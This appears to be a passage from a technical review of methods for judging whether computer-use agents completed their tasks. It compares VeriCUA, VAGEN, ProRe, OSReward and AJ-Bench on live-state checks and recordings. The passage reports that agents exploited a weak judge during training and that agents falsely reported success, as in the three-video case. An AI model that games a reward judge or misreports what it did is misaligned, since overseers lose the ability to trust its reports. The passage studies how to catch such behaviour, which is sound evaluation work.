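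In an experiment with the two large models, F1 was 72.6% with the timeline alone and 74.9% with the question-and-answer loop added, a small gain for 278 runs. Without the loop, removing the notes on what changed at each step lowered F1 to 67.1%, while removing the names of the clicked elements made almost no difference. So most of the benefit came from the written notes on changes, as it did for Behavior Judge. The loop helped more with finding the individual steps that went wrong, raising F1 from 38.7% to 45.7%.

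These runs average about 20 steps, about a sixth the length of AgentHorizon's recordings. Wan and colleagues have not shown how the loop performs on timelines with more than a hundred entries.

SeekJudge worked better as a training reward than the checking scripts did. Wan and colleagues trained two small agents on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, presentation software and the operating system, then used the scripts to measure success on separate tasks. Averaged over both agents and all three areas, the success rate was 3.3 points higher after training with SeekJudge than after training with the scripts, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. In the MobileJudgeBench experiment, the scripts had been the better reward.

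Part of the advantage may come from the form of the reward, since SeekJudge returns a graded score with a bonus for good steps, while a script returns pass or fail. But one agent trained on presentation tasks with only pass-or-fail verdicts from SeekJudge still reached 35.9%, against 30.4% with the scripts. Wan and colleagues also tuned SeekJudge's scoring on about 1,000 runs that the scripts had graded, though a version without that tuning did nearly as well on the same tasks.

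CUAJudge was easier to exploit than SeekJudge. During training, the share of one agent's runs that CUAJudge passed rose by 30 percentage points, while the share that the scripts passed rose by 5. With SeekJudge, the increases were 14 and 10 points. In all these experiments, agents could take at most 15 steps per attempt at a task during training.

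## Success that the screen does not show: VeriCUA and checks of live state

The agentic judges in the AgentHorizon tests could open any frame, but a frame shows only what the software drew on the screen, and some outcomes never appear there. A document looks much the same just before and after a save. An export can fail without a warning, as in the invented unsaved-file run. An agent can change a browser's language with a shell command without changing any visible window. An app may also keep the decisive record in a database, as with the playing queue in MobileJudgeBench, which did not appear in any screenshot the phone judges saw.

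To settle such cases, a judge has to inspect the machine. *VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong released in October 2026, describes a judge that does this when the machine is still available and otherwise works from the recording.

### From the instruction to a verdict

VeriCUA starts once the agent has stopped. On a phone, it lists the relevant apps, folders and databases and looks up how the databases are laid out before writing its requirements. Without this step, a model that doesn't know an application would have to guess where its data is, and might make that guess a condition for success. If the user asked for a saved note, the judge requires that the note exist and contain the right text, and uses the folder it found only to know where to look.

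The judge then picks a check for each requirement. Screen checks take a new screenshot or read the current accessibility tree. Code checks read files, query databases and look up settings. The judge can also write a "checker", a short plan that combines several reads with a test of their results. All these tools are read-only.

The program that runs the tools labels each result as observed state or a claim. Observed state includes files, database rows and frames taken after an action. Claims include the agent's closing message and any frame from before the action whose effect is in question. The judge can use a claim to decide where to check, but not to establish that the agent met a requirement. The labels also separate lasting state, such as a file, from passing state, such as the current screen. Edited text on the screen doesn't show that the agent saved it, so the judge has to check the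 file.

Fixed rules turn these findings into a verdict. On a live machine, one observation of lasting state is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it as unmet takes two separate checks. The run is a success if the agent met every mandatory requirement and a failure if it missed any. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

The program rejects any finding that cites a check it never ran, so the judge can't invent evidence. The judge can still misread real evidence, because a model decides whether a file or a database row supports a requirement.

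### Three clips where the user asked for one

In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and then reported that it had finished. A camera app looks much the same after one recording as after three, so the last screen gave little evidence of the error.

Before each AndroidWorld run, the test program records the contents of the phone's app storage. VeriCUA could therefore count the new videos in the media store, Android's index of photos, videos and sound files. It found more than the one video the user had requested, so it rejected the run.

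Both judges used for comparison passed the run. One was given only the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model had written for the task, with full access to the phone, but it had no record of the phone's state before the run and may only have checked that a video existed.

VeriCUA's prompt for writing requirements includes this case as an example, where "take one video" means exactly one new video. Its other examples include taking a photo and setting the screen to full brightness. If the researchers wrote these rules after studying AndroidWorld runs, the AndroidWorld results are optimistic. Also, some users would be content with three clips.

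In a second case, by contrast, an agent had queued songs in the order the user asked for, but both of the other judges failed the run. VeriCUA read the queue from the app's playback database and passed the run.

### Results on live machines

The researchers tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. All the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did the agents. The table gives their agreement with the benchmarks' checking scripts, in percent, and counts abstentions as failure verdicts:

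| Environment | Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 78.4 | 69.7 | 15.4 |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 82.4 | 84.8 | 16.9 |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5 | 87.9 | 7.7 |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 73.4 | 75.0 | 27.9 |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 75.9 | 78.1 | 25.9 |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 71.6 | 60.0 | 24.8 |
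| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 76.9 | 72.5 | 21.7 |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4 | 60.0 | 5.4 |

VeriCUA has the highest accuracy and the lowest false positive rate on every benchmark. On ScienceBoard, it recognized as many successes as the screenshot judge, so it was more accurate there only because it rejected more failed runs. The generated scripts recognized more successes than VeriCUA on both desktop benchmarks. The researchers attribute the scripts' poor precision on ScienceBoard to queries that checked the wrong place because the model wrote them without first inspecting the software.

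The AndroidWorld test is small. Its percentages are consistent with 74 runs, 33 of them successful, so halving the false positive rate means that VeriCUA passed three failed runs instead of six.

The screenshot judge is also a weak baseline, because it was given only the instruction and the last screen and had to answer in one word. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much live access would help a judge that already has the whole recording.

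The researchers also looked separately at runs in which the agent wrongly reported success. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these reports, and in each environment it rejected more than either of the other judges. The generated scripts rarely caught a false report on ScienceBoard. Some of VeriCUA's rejections may be abstentions, given how the paper scores abstentions.

### What the abstentions hide

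VeriCUA gave a verdict on 82% of AndroidWorld runs, 78% of OSWorld runs and 70% of ScienceBoard runs, and those verdicts were right 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of the time, respectively. These accuracy rates aren't comparable with the screenshot judge's, which covers every run, including those too unclear for VeriCUA to decide.

The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened to the rest. The OSWorld counts may be off by one:

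| Outcome | AndroidWorld, 74 runs | OSWorld, 361 runs | ScienceBoard, 169 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA's verdict was right | 58 | 250 | 109 |
| VeriCUA's verdict was wrong | 3 | 32 | 10 |
| VeriCUA abstained on a success | 4 | 42 | 13 |
| VeriCUA abstained on a failure | 9 | 37 | 37 |
| Screenshot judge was right | 58 | 265 | 121 |
| Screenshot judge was wrong | 16 | 96 | 48 |

VeriCUA's accuracy figure counts every abstention on a failed run as correct. Without those abstentions, it gave no more correct verdicts than the screenshot judge in any environment, and fewer on the two desktop benchmarks. However, it gave only a third to a fifth as many wrong verdicts.

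A developer collecting successful runs as training data can discard the runs on which VeriCUA abstains, which leaves much cleaner labels. Abstentions matter more for a benchmark, because it needs a verdict on every run. Counting them as failures lowers the agent's measured success rate, since VeriCUA abstained on about a quarter of the successful runs on OSWorld and a third of those on ScienceBoard.

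### Scripts that read the same files

The reference labels also favour a judge that checks live state, because they come from scripts that inspect stored state themselves. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had full administrator access and could read everything the scripts can read. Two programs that read the same database will tend to agree, even when both miss what the user wanted.

On OSWorld, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives were runs that the script had wrongly marked as failures, according to the researchers. Correcting those labels alone would cut its false positive rate from 13.9% to about 5%. But the screenshot judge presumably passed some of the same runs, so its rate would fall too, and the corrected gap between the two judges is unknown. Human labels give a better test. Cui and colleagues used them in a comparison where a judge with live access beat one with 15 screenshots by eight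 points.

VeriCUA's other limit is that it needs access to a machine kept in the state in which the agent left it. On AndroidWorld, restoring a saved state takes about 15 seconds and judging it takes another minute and a half. This is feasible in a test environment but impossible for a stored collection of old recordings. An order placed on a live shopping site is also out of reach, because it is recorded on the shop's server, which the judge can't query.

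### Code checks against screen checks

The researchers also ran VeriCUA with screen checks only on the same 74 AndroidWorld runs, to measure what the code checks add. With screen checks only, it decided 33 runs and got 4 wrong. With code checks added, it decided 61 and got 3 wrong. The number of successes it recognized rose from 19 to 29, and it passed three failed runs in both setups. Every correct verdict that the code checks added relied on a file or an app's stored data.

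The gain is large partly because VeriCUA's screen checks are so limited. The judge can't open the gallery or scroll through a list, so it sees only the screen that the agent left open.

Checks of stored state weren't always enough either. For example, a file listing can be used to confirm that a photo exists, but not what is in it. In a second test, on AndroidWorld runs chosen for their difficulty, the best single pass with code and interface-text checks agreed with the scripts on 79.1% of the runs. Combining three such passes raised this to 80.9%, and adding a pass that could also look at screenshots and image files raised it to 87.0%.

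### The same method on recordings

When only a recording is left, VeriCUA follows the same procedure with different tools. It searches the action log, opens and enlarges frames, and reads the accessibility trees if the recording has them. It makes up to three passes, looking first for supporting evidence and then for refuting evidence. If these don't settle whether the task succeeded, it falls back on an initial verdict, which a single request produced from the last five frames and the log.

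The main test set was OSReward, which has 1,019 runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each run from its full recording and agreed unanimously on 75% of those they labelled. Senior reviewers settled the rest and dropped 109 runs of doubtful quality. A guessed answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. Because the annotators worked from recordings, they might well have labelled a run a success if an edit had silently failed to save. OSReward therefore tests how well a judge reads a recording, and is weak evidence of how well it detects outcomes the screen does not show.

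Its hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about, and 70% of them are failures. The best of 27 judges, Claude Opus 4.8, dropped from 89.7% accuracy on the full set to 69.7% on this subset, the same as a judge that always answers "failure". The next table compares VeriCUA with *OSReward*'s own judge on the hard subset, with Gemini 3 Flash as the backbone for both. The counts follow from the published percentages:

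| Judge | Successes passed, of 86 | Failures passed, of 198 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, last five frames and log | 74 | 110 | 57.0% | 65.2% |
| VeriCUA | 54 | 52 | 70.4% | 68.3% |

The 13-point gain in accuracy comes mostly from strictness, which raises accuracy on a set with so many failures. VeriCUA passed less than half as many failed runs but also missed 20 more successful ones. Balanced accuracy rose by 3.1 points, about as much as chance could produce on 284 runs.

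On the full set, VeriCUA had no advantage over the single request. Its accuracy was 87.2% against 87.0%, and its balanced accuracy was lower, at 86.3% against 88.2%. It used about 350,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. VeriCUA beat those three judges on both sets, but the researchers had considerably simplified two of the judges.

### More frames, less text

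In *OSReward*, varying the number of final frames made no clear difference to the judges' accuracy. Changing which frames they saw, to the last three or to the first and the last two, moved accuracy by less than half a point. These changes flipped 5% to 7% of the individual verdicts, but about as many flipped when the same judge was asked the same question again.

*VeriCUA* repeated the experiment and found that more final frames did improve accuracy on the hard subset, though not to VeriCUA's level. On the full set, they again made little difference. Both results would make sense if most runs can be judged from the log and the last few screens, and only the hard ones depend on an earlier frame. But a judge that became stricter would also gain accuracy on the hard subset, so the improvement may not come from reading the frames better.

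Removing text mattered more. Removing both the agent's reasoning and its actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the judges' verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so most of the useful information in the text came from the actions.

Training can make a judge less likely to mistake a failure for a success. OSReward fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 verdicts that several strong judges had agreed on. This raised the share of failures it caught in the hard subset from 14% to 58%, but lowered the share of successes it recognized from 98% to 66%. Judging the full benchmark costs about $1.36 with this model and $45 with GPT-5.5.

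### Accessibility trees on WebArena

VeriCUA's WebArena recordings include accessibility trees, so the researchers could test it with the trees, the screenshots or both:

| Evidence | Accuracy | Runs settled without the fallback | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

With screenshots alone, two thirds of the verdicts came from the initial request, and the exploration that followed settled none of those runs. Adding the trees let VeriCUA reach its own verdict on most runs, but its accuracy did not improve. The percentages fit a sample of 60 runs, or a multiple of 60, so the drop with trees alone could be as small as two runs.

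On all 715 WebArena recordings, VeriCUA had an accuracy of 82.7% with both kinds of evidence. The three simpler judges scored between 75.4% and 81.3% with both and between 77.3% and 81.1% with trees alone. None of their scores changed by more than two points, so the form of the evidence mattered little here.

The trees do help in some cases. In one run, the user wanted cheap shoes from a shop category, and the final screen showed cheap shoes. But the tree showed that the page was a keyword search and that some prices were above the limit.

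### Judges that can click: VAGEN and ProRe

VAGEN, the judge that Cui and colleagues released in February 2026, can operate the interface as the agent did. It works in three stages, from cheap evidence to expensive:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's steps, from which another model has removed the agent's plans and opinions. If the outcome is clear, it stops.
2. It opens earlier screenshots.
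3. It runs shell commands or Python code, or clicks through the interface. If the user wanted to buy a book, for example, it can open the order page.

Cui and colleagues removed these tools in turn and measured agreement with OSWorld-Verified's scripts on 361 runs by a strong agent:

| Tools available | Accuracy | Average steps per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 17.4 |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 19.7 |
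| No earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 21.3 |
| No control of the interface | 79.4% | 7.2 |
| Recording only | 78.5% | 6.4 |

Clicking accounts for most of the gain, and shell and Python together account for about four runs. Code checks mattered far more in VeriCUA, presumably because it had no other way to see beyond the final screen. The third row also shows that live access doesn't replace the recording, because the judge took more steps and was right less often without the earlier screenshots.

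A judge that can click can also change the state it is meant to check. When Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on the same machine, they told it not to change anything important and had a second model check its commands. Accuracy was only slightly lower without this restriction, so the judge rarely did much damage, but they still recommend running it in a sandbox with limited permissions.

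In *ProRe* (2025), a general reasoning model decides what to check, and separate agents carry out the checks in the environment. The reasoning model compares their reports with what the recording suggests. Cui and colleagues rebuilt ProRe to compare it with their own judge. Against human labels, it reached 87.3% on the strong agent's desktop runs, 2.6 points above the best judge that had only recordings and 5.6 points below VAGEN. ProRe used about twice as many images as VAGEN. Cui and colleagues blame its design, in which the reasoning model writes its questions without seeing the run or the machine and sometimes asks about things that aren't there.

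Live access helped less on phones. On AndroidWorld, the best recording-only judge agreed with the scripts on 87.9% of the strong agent's runs, ProRe on 91.4% and VAGEN on 93.1%. With 116 tasks, VAGEN agreed on two more runs than ProRe and six more than the recording-only judge.

VAGEN also worked better than ProRe as a training reward. When Cui and colleagues trained an agent on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's verdicts and to 30.5% with ProRe's.

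### When access doesn't help: AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench*, released in April 2026, compares the same model as a judge with and without tools. To rebuild the state in which an agent left a machine, the benchmark replays the agent's recorded actions. Its desktop part uses OSWorld office tasks, and another part covers changes to files and to databases in Postgres, a widely used database system. The table gives F1, in percent:

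| Task type | Runs | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

The largest gains are on office tasks, where a judge can open the finished document. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepts only text, so without tools it did not see the documents. Its gains therefore don't show how much live access would help a judge that has the screenshots.

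Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score on Postgres by only 1.8 points. If half the runs succeeded, a judge that passed every run would score 66.7%, and GPT-5 mini did hardly better. The decisive facts were all in a database it could query, so it missed evidence that was available to it.

More reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem. GPT-5 mini's average F1 across the whole benchmark rose from 72.4% at low reasoning effort to 76.0% at medium, then fell to 73.8% at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off. Raising the limit on tool calls did help, especially when the limit had been small.

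Giving the judge more kinds of input did not always help either. *AJ-Bench* tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash as judges with screenshots, accessibility trees or both from the live machine. Both together worked best for spreadsheets, screenshots alone worked best for text documents, and for presentations the trees did about as well alone as with screenshots. The paper suggests that the combined input may have sometimes distracted the judge. There were only 24 to 42 runs of each type, so one or two verdicts could change the order.
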